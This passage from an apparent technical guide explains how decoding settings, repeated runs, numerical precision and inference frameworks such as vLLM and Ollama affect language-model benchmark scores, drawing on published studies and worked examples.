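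The human figure of 77 per cent should also be read with some care. Each label is the preference of one researcher. For the comparison, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair, often a different person for each proposal, and left out ties. A more conventional calculation gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 pairs. The researchers, unlike the models, had also talked to a colleague before settling their scores. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

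Filtering made it possible to test the models, because nobody can validate a grader against labels that other experts fail to reproduce. But it also removed the closely matched pairs, so a model that reached 77 per cent on these 92 pairs might still be of little use to a funder choosing between two good proposals.

For some tasks, benchmark builders can replace expert opinion with a measured result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and a separate coding agent run them. The score depended on the results and the computing time needed to reach them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result is consistent with the low scores on TASTE, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from judging which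 proposal is worth pursuing. Measuring results removes the need for a grader whose taste matches the experts', but only for problems where an experiment can produce a score within the time and computing budget.

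## Choosing between greedy and sampled decoding

Each model in MedQADE answered each question once, so the physicians marked only one answer per model and question. Generating the answers again with sampled decoding would have changed some of them, and some of the marks. Many benchmark builders use greedy decoding to avoid this variation. This makes the score more repeatable, but the score then measures how the model performs under greedy decoding, which may differ from how it performs under sampled decoding.

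### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these numbers into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

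The same result comes from raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Testers often combine temperature with top-p, also called nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that group. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature at 1, it would keep tokens A and B in the example, with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and never draw C.

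Top-p matters because a setting of 1 keeps every token in the vocabulary, including many thousands of unsuitable ones. Each of these has a tiny probability, but they may have a combined probability of 1 per cent at every step. An answer of 500 tokens would then contain at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time.

### Why greedy accuracy is a different quantity

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and follows only that continuation. It never revises an earlier choice, even one that leads to a bad output.

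Suppose a model can begin its answer to a pharmacy question in three ways. The most likely opening, with a probability of 0.4, starts from the standard adult dose and leads to a wrong answer. The other two, with probabilities of 0.3 each, start from the patient's kidney function or weight, and both lead to the right answer. Greedy decoding always takes the first opening and scores 0. Sampling at temperature 1 scores 60 per cent on average, which falls to 53 per cent at temperature 0.5 and 32 per cent at 0.2.

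In the reverse case, the most likely opening leads to the right answer and the other two lead to wrong ones. Greedy decoding then scores 100 per cent, and sampling at temperature 1 averages 40 per cent.

Greedy accuracy is therefore a different quantity from average sampled accuracy, not a noise-free estimate of it. Greedy decoding would score 0 on the first question in every run, however often users of a product that samples its answers got the right one. Greedy decoding also does not reliably find a model's most common answer. On the first question, the right answer is more common than the wrong one, by 60 to 40, but greedy decoding picks the wrong one because the right answer's probability is split between two openings.

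These differences do not necessarily cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose that for model X, 80 questions out of 100 are like the reversed case and 20 are like the original. X scores 80 per cent with greedy decoding and averages 44 per cent with sampling. Model Y always gets the same 60 questions right, so it scores 60 per cent either way. X ranks first with greedy decoding and Y ranks first with sampling, and each ranking is correct for models used with that decoding method.

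### Greedy and sampled scores in older models

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap on seven general benchmarks by comparing one greedy run with the average of 16 to 128 runs sampled at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1. The models are now old, but the pattern is informative. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Sampled average | Gap between best and worst sampled run |
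|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6 | 82.4 | 1.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most benchmarks, with the largest gap in programming. This makes sense because sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the model many chances to draw a token that breaks the program. The choice of decoding method mattered least where the answer had to be short or chosen from a list.

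The exception was AlpacaEval, in which a grader model compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's answers. Sampling did better there for six of the seven models, though usually by a point or less. Song and colleagues suggest this is because AlpacaEval's requests are easier and more often ask for information, while the other open-ended benchmarks contain more programming.

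The choice of decoding could also change which model ranked higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 versus 23.5) but lower with sampling (16.1 versus 18.4).

Larger models were not consistently more stable. The standard deviation of Qwen2's HumanEval score was 2.1 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 4.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's higher average score (48.2 per cent, against 10.8 for the smaller one) probably explains part of this difference, since a score near 50 per cent has more room to vary than one near zero.

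Alignment training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people prefer, had a clearer effect. Song and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B trained with several alignment methods and found that scores on four of the benchmarks varied less from run to run, but two of the methods also lowered the score on MMLU.

One of their examples shows why a higher greedy score is not always better evidence of ability. A boy's parents pay 60 dollars for ten karate classes and won't sign him up again if the cost comes to more than 10 dollars per class attended, so he can miss at most four. Qwen2-7B got this right with greedy decoding and wrong in 89 per cent of 128 samples. But the greedy answer reached the right number through wrong reasoning. It divided 60 by 10 to get 6 dollars per class, then subtracted this from 10 to get four classes. The samples give a better idea of how well the model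 could solve this problem.

The choice of sampling temperature can also affect some models' scores much more than others'. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran six older models ten times each on 159 TypeScript programming problems. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1, CodeLlama-34B's average fell from 50.3 to 40.8 per cent, while Qwen-2.5-32B's fell only from 82.3 to 81.5. The order of the six models stayed the same, but DeepSeek Coder 33B's lead over Gemma-2-27B shrank from 4.4 points to 0.8.

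In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had models turn a description into code and back again until the code failed. They likewise found that changing the temperature or the prompt left the ranking nearly unchanged, with rank correlations above 0.95. Decoding settings are therefore unlikely to turn a weak programming model into a leading one, but they can easily change which of two models a few points apart ranks higher.

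### Repetition in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and under greedy decoding they can get stuck repeating parts of it. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, the share of looping answers ranged from 4 per cent for QwQ-32B to 76 per cent for a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1 model. Looping became less common as the temperature rose.

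Part of their explanation resembles the example of the three openings. Suppose that at some point in the working, the training texts repeat an earlier fact 20 per cent of the time and take a useful new step the other 80 per cent. The right new step depends on the problem, and the model cannot predict which of ten possible steps fits, so it gives each a probability of 8 per cent. Repeating the fact, at 20 per cent, is the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time this situation arises.

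Repetition also reinforces itself, because text that has already appeared several times becomes more probable. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that greedy decoding keeps only one candidate text, so it cannot try another path once a loop begins. The loop usually continues until the model reaches its token limit, often without giving an answer.

How often a model loops can depend on the difficulty of the question. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small model, looped in 51 per cent of its answers to hard problems and 13 per cent of its answers to easy ones. A greedy score could therefore understate a reasoning model's ability most on hard questions, which matter most to benchmark builders. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated that they were about to present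 it. Whether such an answer counts as correct depends on how the evaluation harness extracts it.

Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than necessary at high temperatures. The models they tested were small or medium-sized and dated from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones looped less, so today's leading models may rarely loop. But many domain-specific benchmarks include small open models, since hospitals and law firms can run these on their own computers.

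Loops can also distort measurements other than accuracy. In *An Empirical Study of Speculative Decoding on Software Engineering Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making models generate text faster, using greedy decoding for reproducibility. They found widespread infinite loops in complex agent tasks, which distorted the measured speeds. Some of these methods run faster on repetitive text because it is easy to predict. Greedy decoding may have contributed to the loops, although agents can also repeat failed actions for other reasons.

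### Recommended settings and variation between runs

Developers usually advise against greedy decoding for reasoning models. They mostly recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Some commercial services do not let users set a reasoning model's temperature, so testers who use them cannot choose greedy decoding and have to deal with the variation between runs in some other way.

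Published scores follow no common standard for decoding settings or number of runs, so a table that lists them side by side can compare different quantities. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) collects the settings behind reported results on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems. DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 and averaged 64 runs for its small R1 models. OpenThinker-32B's developers used a temperature of 0.7 and five runs, and LIMO's developers used greedy decoding and one run.

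Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran nine models 20 times each, changing the random seed that determines which tokens are drawn, and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on small tests. The 15-point figure is probably a range or a mistake, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. In their main results, the standard deviation on the 2024 AIME was between 3.3 and 7.7 points for ten versions of the same small model.

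The original model averaged 28.7 per cent over ten runs, and Open-RS2, a version with further training, averaged 31.3 per cent. Their scores varied so much that a team running each model only once would have had about a one in five chance of seeing Open-RS2 ahead by 10 points or more.

Higher temperatures generally improved these reasoning models' scores, the reverse of what Song and colleagues had mostly found, but also increased the variation between runs. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved some scores by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model. This is fairer than giving every model a setting that suits only one of them, but the tester should tune on questions outside the benchmark, because choosing the best of eleven temperatures on the benchmark's own 30 problems would partly reward luck.

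They also recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Five may not be enough, as the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which uses 50 runs on the 2025 AIME, warns that two separate sets of five runs can still lead to different conclusions.

A model's average score can stay stable across random seeds even when its individual answers change. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 80 per cent of individual test runs had the same verdict with all three seeds. Yet the models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 or higher between seeds, because many small changes in both directions mostly cancelled out. Someone choosing a model could trust a ranking based on these overall scores, but someone studying why a model failed on a particular task would need to look at more than one attempt.

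### What to do with several answers

A tester who has K sampled answers to a question can score them in several ways. The average is the share of the answers that are right. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, grades only the most common final answer. The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are.

The table shows these measures for the two pharmacy questions, with five answers to each. All the wrong openings are assumed to lead to the same wrong dose.

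| Measure | Likeliest opening is wrong (%) | Likeliest opening is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0 | 100 |
| Average of sampled answers | 60 | 40 |
| Majority vote of five | 68 | 32 |
| At least one of five right (pass@5) | 99 | 92 |
| All five right (pass^5) | 8 | 1 |

The same model can therefore score anything from 0 to 99 per cent on the first question, without any change in its probabilities.

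Testers usually estimate pass@k by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that are right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If 3 of 10 answers are right, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92 per cent. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83 per cent, but estimates made this way are too low on average. The tester applies the formula to each question and averages the results. With k = 1, the formula gives c/n, the ordinary average.

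The average suits a product that gives each user one sampled answer, such as a chat assistant for nurses, because it estimates how often a nurse who asks once will get a right answer.

Majority voting suits a product that will itself generate several answers and vote. It requires final answers that software can compare, such as a dose or a diagnosis code, so it is difficult to apply to a legal memo. It can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong dose 60 per cent of the time, more votes make that dose more likely to win. But a right answer with only 40 per cent of the votes can win if the wrong answers are scattered over many doses.

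Pass@k is appropriate when there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that passes, but a nurse given ten different doses has no such test to choose between them. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B could beat GPT-4-Turbo on three benchmarks if a perfect judge chose the best of its answers. The models they used to choose between answers also improved the results, but did much worse than the perfect judge.

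One of those three benchmarks was multiple choice. Pass@k is particularly misleading for that format because someone who guesses at random among four options has a 76 per cent chance of being right at least once in five tries.

Where a single failure could do serious harm, pass^k is more informative. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to get a whole family right consistently across repeated tries. The weakest model scored 18.6 per cent.

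Some of that drop is to be expected, since a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right each time would give four right answers in a row only 89 per cent of the time. The questions are also harder for models than a random selection of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues based them on prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so the result may have little bearing on a model that only reads contracts. But it shows that even very strong models can be inconsistent on simple tasks, and a hospital that plans to automate thousands of routine checks should measure its model's consistency directly.

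### How much repeated runs reduce the error

Repeating a benchmark reduces only one part of the error in its score. For each item, the model has some probability of giving a right answer. These probabilities differ between items, and their variance is B. The answers to a single item also vary from run to run, and the average of that variance is W. For N items with K answers each, the standard error of the average score is:

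standard error = √((B + W/K) / N)

The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from a larger population of tasks and that they are independent. Ten questions about the same patient, for example, would not be independent.

The table below gives standard errors for a benchmark with 200 items, B = 0.13 and W = 0.08, which corresponds to an average score of 70 per cent. The middle column gives the standard error when the average score is used to estimate how the model would do on all tasks of this kind. The last column leaves out B and shows how precisely the tester knows the model's average on these 200 items.

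| Answers per item (K) | All tasks of this kind (points) | These 200 items only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 0 |

Five runs more than halve the uncertainty about these items, but reduce the uncertainty about the wider population only from 3.2 to 2.7 points. No number of repeats will bring the wider uncertainty below 2.5 points, whereas doubling the benchmark to 400 items with one answer each would bring it to 2.3. New items are a better use of computing time than repeats if the builder can get them, but in a specialised field they usually cost much more than another run.

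The limit is most severe on small tests. The original model's standard deviation of 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME implies a B of about 0.14 and a W of about 0.07. The average of ten runs estimates the model's expected score on those 30 problems with a standard error of about 1.5 points. As an estimate of its expected score on similar problems in general, the same average has a standard error of nearly 7 points, compared with about 8 for a single run.

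Greedy decoding does not remove the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of items. Each item gets either 0 or 1, so a greedy score of 70 per cent on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 points, the same as one sampled run with the same score. A different set of 200 items would change the greedy score just as much as the sampled one, although the greedy score may look more precise because it hardly changes on a rerun.

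A tester can estimate W from as few as two sampled runs, but not from a single greedy run. An item with c correct answers out of K contributes c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)), and the average over all items estimates W. Subtracting W/K from the variance of the items' average scores gives B. Such a pilot shows whether repeats are worth running. If W is close to zero, as it may be on a multiple-choice test, a second run adds almost nothing.

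### When to use greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is the right choice when the product will also use it. If a hospital's software extracts drug names from letters at temperature zero, the benchmark should use temperature zero too, because an average over sampled outputs would measure performance at a setting the hospital doesn't use.

Greedy decoding is also useful for finding faults in the evaluation harness. If a tester changes the extraction rule and the score moves by 3 points, the rule is probably the cause, because greedy decoding removes most of the other explanations. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) used it this way in *The Silent Hyperparameter* to isolate the effect of the inference framework. They found differences of up to 16.6 points between frameworks, so a greedy score is repeatable only on a fixed set-up.

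A single greedy run can be a reasonable way to save money when a model does not write long reasoning, especially if the answers are short. An evaluator who can afford only one run must choose between a greedy score, which may differ systematically from what users will see, and a sampled score, which is right on average but noisier. The gap between the two is usually small on multiple-choice tests, but it was large on programming tasks for many older models, so it is worth repeating even 50 of the items a few times with sampled decoding to measure it.

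For a reasoning model, sampling at the developer's recommended temperature over several runs is a better default than greedy decoding. A tester who still uses greedy decoding should report how many answers reached the token limit, since a high number would suggest that the score partly measures looping.

Readers need the temperature, top-p, number of runs and scoring rule to interpret a score, whether decoding was greedy or sampled. Testers should take these from the run's logs, because the stated settings can be wrong, as they were for the cybersecurity benchmark CyberMetric.

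## Fixing the inference framework

A model can produce different text with the same weights, prompt and greedy decoding if the tester changes the inference framework, the graphics processor (GPU) or the number of requests the GPU handles at once. Some differences come from the framework's default settings, which the tester can correct, but others come from rounding and are much harder to remove.

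### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but only even numbers from there to 4,096. The sum 2,048 + 1 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for such ties rounds it to 2,048. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

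(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

Each logit is a sum of many products, which a GPU splits into parts and adds up in parallel. The order of addition can slightly change the total, and it depends on the framework, the type of GPU and the number of requests being processed. Most GPU programs keep running totals in FP32, a 32-bit format, and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding to 16 bits causes most of the error. Two slightly different FP32 totals usually round to the same 16-bit number, but they can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The difference then tends to grow through the model's layers.

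These differences change the text when two tokens are almost equally likely. BF16, the other common 16-bit format, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 1/8. For example, a model might begin its answer to a pharmacy question with "The usual dose is 500 mg". In one framework, the logits for the next token are 20.125 for "so" and 20 for "but". Greedy decoding picks "so", and the final recommendation is 500 mg. Another framework adds the numbers in a different order and gets 20 for "so" and 20.125 for "but". Greedy decoding then picks "but", the model generates a caveat about the patient's weak kidneys, and the final recommendation is 250 mg.

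*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. In one run, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, so a single BF16 rounding step could have caused the difference between the two runs.

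Sometimes rounding gives the two leading tokens exactly the same logit. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 100 school mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16. The text differed on 59 of them, and in 30 of those cases the top two tokens were tied in BF16. The choice then depends on how the software breaks ties. PyTorch, the library that Hugging Face transformers runs on, takes the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy, another inference framework, picks one arbitrarily, depending on the timing of parallel processes.

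### Batch size, hardware and precision

To measure how much this affects scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups. These combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The batch size is the number of requests the software processes together. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.

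| Model | BF16, AIME 2024 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME 2024 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME 2024 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

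The first two models are reasoning models, whose long answers give rounding more chances to change a token. A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 greedy runs on 30 problems means that the best and worst set-ups differed by at least six problems, or 20 points. That is at least as much variation as small reasoning models show between sampled runs on the same test. The same model's answers also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem in BF16. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, scores varied much less because changes in individual answers mostly cancelled out.

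Precision had a much larger effect than the hardware. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the leading token's probability fluctuated between set-ups before the texts diverged. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME with A100 GPUs, it fluctuated by about 0.42 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16. Fluctuations were generally slightly larger with smaller batches and on A100 rather than L40S GPUs. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased them on the L40S but often not on the A100. None of these three factors had a clear effect on the variation in accuracy, because a fluctuation matters only if it changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and even then the final answer often stays the same.

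Yuan and colleagues also report that scores varied between set-ups when the models sampled their answers. For the same reasoning model in BF16 on AIME, the standard deviation across six set-ups was 1.7 points when scores were averaged over 16 runs and 0.4 points over 64 runs. They attribute the variation largely to limited precision. But the corresponding figures in FP32 were 1.2 and 0.7 points, and ordinary sampling noise would produce standard deviations of about this size, so there is only weak evidence that rounding adds much noise to sampled scores.

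Rounding also affects answers in specialised fields. Zhu and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems, using three types of GPU. Compared with an FP32 reference, BF16 changed between 8 and 17 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, and FP16 changed between 4 and 6 per cent.

Changing the numerical format can correct some answers while making others wrong, so the score may barely move. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 school mathematics problems, 9 answers were right only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so the score was 27 per cent in BF16 and 28 per cent in FP16. For Llama-3.2-3B, which used its normal prompt format and scored 66 per cent, only 2 per cent of answers changed between right and wrong.

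If each change is equally likely to help or hurt, k changes will typically move the score by about √k questions. That is about 4.4 points for 19 changes on a 100-question benchmark, and about 1.4 points for 190 changes on a 1,000-question benchmark. On a small benchmark, these changes alone can reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

### Six frameworks with the same weights

Changing the framework can also change the prompt and the decoding settings. Pape and colleagues compared five frameworks (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with Hugging Face transformers as the reference. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks covering school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), factual questions and programming. Every run used greedy decoding, FP16 and the same type of GPU, and handled one request at a time to exclude batching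 effects. They applied each model's chat template, which marks where the user's and the model's turns begin, before passing the prompt to the framework.

The largest difference between frameworks was 16.6 points, when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47 per cent on GSM8K in transformers and 61.87 per cent in Ollama. But across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst framework was 3.3 points, and only three gaps were larger than 6 points. On GSM8K, three of the five models scored within 0.4 points of each other in every framework.

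The differences also appear without greedy decoding and on another type of GPU. At a temperature of 0.7, the DeepSeek model still scored only 61.7 per cent in Ollama, and on the other GPU the gap between frameworks was 17.2 points.

Using transformers for everything would avoid these differences but take much longer. When Pape and colleagues ran a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, transformers generated about 12 tokens per second and SGLang about 137, so a test that takes one day in SGLang would take more than eleven days in transformers.

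### Defaults that testers can correct

Two default settings caused most of the largest gaps. The first adds an extra token to the prompt. Many models expect a special token at the start of a text, and the chat template already supplies it. Ollama added another, even with the option that should have made it use the prompt as written. LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model.

The second is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. It usually divides their positive logits by 1.1, so a logit of 22 becomes 20. This can stop a model from repeating itself, but a mathematics solution has to repeat numbers as it carries them from one step to the next. A penalty of 1.0 has no effect.

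Pape and colleagues corrected each default separately and ran GSM8K again:

| Framework and model | Original score | Without the extra start token | With a repetition penalty of 1.0 | Score in transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.87 | 69.22 | 73.54 | 78.47 |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30 | 82.64 | 75.97 | 84.23 |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.54 | 78.24 | – | 78.47 |
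| Ollama, Qwen3 4B | 90.75 | – | 90.75 | 90.83 |

The extra token does not affect Qwen3 4B because that model's template has no start token. For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, the two corrections gain 7.35 and 11.67 points. Their sum exceeds the 16.6-point gap between Ollama and transformers, so the effects probably overlap and making both corrections would gain less than the sum.

Removing LMDeploy's extra token brings the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores to within 0.3 points of each other across the five frameworks other than Ollama. Most of the headline difference on this benchmark therefore came from default settings rather than the frameworks' numerical computation.

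### Numerical drift that remains

Differences in arithmetic matter more on GPQA, which has only 198 questions. The DeepSeek model's GPQA scores ranged from 31.31 to 35.86 per cent across the frameworks other than Ollama, a gap of nine questions. Removing LMDeploy's extra token did not change the model's GPQA score in that framework.

To find the sources, Pape and colleagues switched off individual features that speed up the frameworks. One is prefix caching, which stores the calculations for the beginning of a prompt for reuse. Disabling it raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. Disabling CUDA graphs, which launch a recorded sequence of GPU operations together, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points in either direction. When they made LMDeploy break ties the way PyTorch does, the DeepSeek model's score fell by 3.54 points.

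None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores, so numerical drift behaves much like noise across many models and questions, whereas an unsuitable default can push a model's score in the same direction across questions. But a tester cannot average out the drift by repeating greedy runs in the same framework. Within each of the six frameworks, the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score was identical across twelve random seeds, including the 61.87 per cent in Ollama. Identical scores on repeated runs therefore do not show that another framework would give the same score.

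### How often the ranking changes

Despite these gaps, Pape and colleagues found that the five models ranked in the same order as in transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of framework and benchmark. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model led Qwen3 4B by one question, with 35.86 per cent to 35.35. In transformers, Qwen3 4B led by 35.86 to 33.33.

This is reassuring for separating strong models from weak ones, but less so for close comparisons, because most of the five models were far apart. It also applies only when every model runs in the same framework. If a team tested Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama and compared it with the DeepSeek model's published score from transformers, Llama would appear to trail 74.3 to 78.5 on GSM8K. Llama led when both models ran in the same framework, whether transformers or Ollama.

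### Smaller models and wrapper software

A second study, *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, August 2026), tested small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. It called Hugging Face transformers directly for the reference scores, then tested transformers' own simplified interface (called a pipeline), LangChain (which adds a layer around a framework for managing prompts), vLLM and Ollama.

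Each set-up ran in four generation modes. The first used greedy decoding, the second used sampling with the same settings everywhere, the third fixed only the maximum answer length, and the fourth left every setting at its default.

Under greedy decoding, they compared each alternative with the reference on 33 results, made up of 11 measures for each of the three models. The number of statistically significant differences was:

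| Framework or wrapper | Significant differences out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face pipeline | 0 |
| vLLM | 10 |
| LangChain | 16 |
| Ollama | 20 |

Some of these differences were small. One benchmark had 58,492 questions, enough to make even a slight shift statistically significant. Gemma's scores in Ollama differed from the reference by only 1 point on average, yet four of the 11 differences were significant. Llama's differed by an average of 5.5 points in Ollama and 4.9 in LangChain. LangChain used the same model and generation code as the reference, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute its differences to how it handles prompts.

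All ten of vLLM's significant differences came from Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute them to how vLLM performs its calculations, but different default repetition penalties may have contributed. Qwen's default was 1.1 in Hugging Face and 1.0 in vLLM, and their list of settings for the greedy mode does not include the penalty. The penalty is probably not the whole explanation, because Qwen still differed significantly on eight measures in the mode that set it to 1.1 everywhere.

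The study's best-known figure, that 39 per cent of the variability comes from the framework, is easy to misread. For each model and benchmark, Masoudian and colleagues calculated how much the score varied between the five set-ups, then averaged these variances. The average was 0.00074 with greedy decoding, 0.00112 with matched sampling and 0.00190 with default settings. The first figure is 39 per cent of the last:

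0.00074 / 0.00190 = 0.39

After greedy decoding removes the sampling noise and most of the differences in defaults, 39 per cent of the variance between frameworks remains. This does not mean that the framework accounts for 39 per cent of a model's score, or of the differences between models. The split is also approximate because, as Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge, the sources of variance can interact.

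By default, vLLM stopped after 16 new tokens and Hugging Face after 20, while Ollama had no limit. A model that begins by restating the question could run out of tokens in vLLM before giving its answer.

### What the two studies show together

Both studies found that the effect of the framework depends heavily on the model, and that Ollama's results often differed most from the reference. In both, more individual answers changed than one would expect from the scores. When Pape and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model, its answers to 27 per cent of GSM8K questions differed between Ollama and transformers. Masoudian and colleagues counted how often a change of framework and generation mode altered more than 5 per cent of the verdicts on a benchmark. For Llama, this happened in 14 of 16 combinations on four of the six benchmarks, and for Gemma in at most 4 of 16 on any benchmark.

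However, the studies differ somewhat in the questions they address. Pape and colleagues applied the chat template themselves and reversed suspected causes one at a time, which gives stronger evidence about why scores differ. Masoudian and colleagues let wrappers such as LangChain format the prompts, as many users would, so their results combine more sources of difference. The models in Masoudian and colleagues' study also gave mostly short answers, whereas Pape and colleagues included long reasoning, which gives one changed token more chances to alter the result.

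Neither study tested a model with more than 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect for much larger models is uncertain. However, the extra start token and the repetition penalty could affect a model of any size.

### Checking the framework before a full run

A tester who knows which framework a product will use should start with that framework and its settings. A clinic that plans to use Ollama with its default penalty needs to know how the model performs with that penalty, even if it would do better without it. This also applies to safety tests. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the rate at which hostile prompts got harmful answers from the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between frameworks. For a general comparison of models, correcting the defaults is fairer.

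In either case, the tester should choose the framework before seeing the scores. Pape and colleagues found no framework that was best for every model, so trying several and reporting only the best score would inflate the result.

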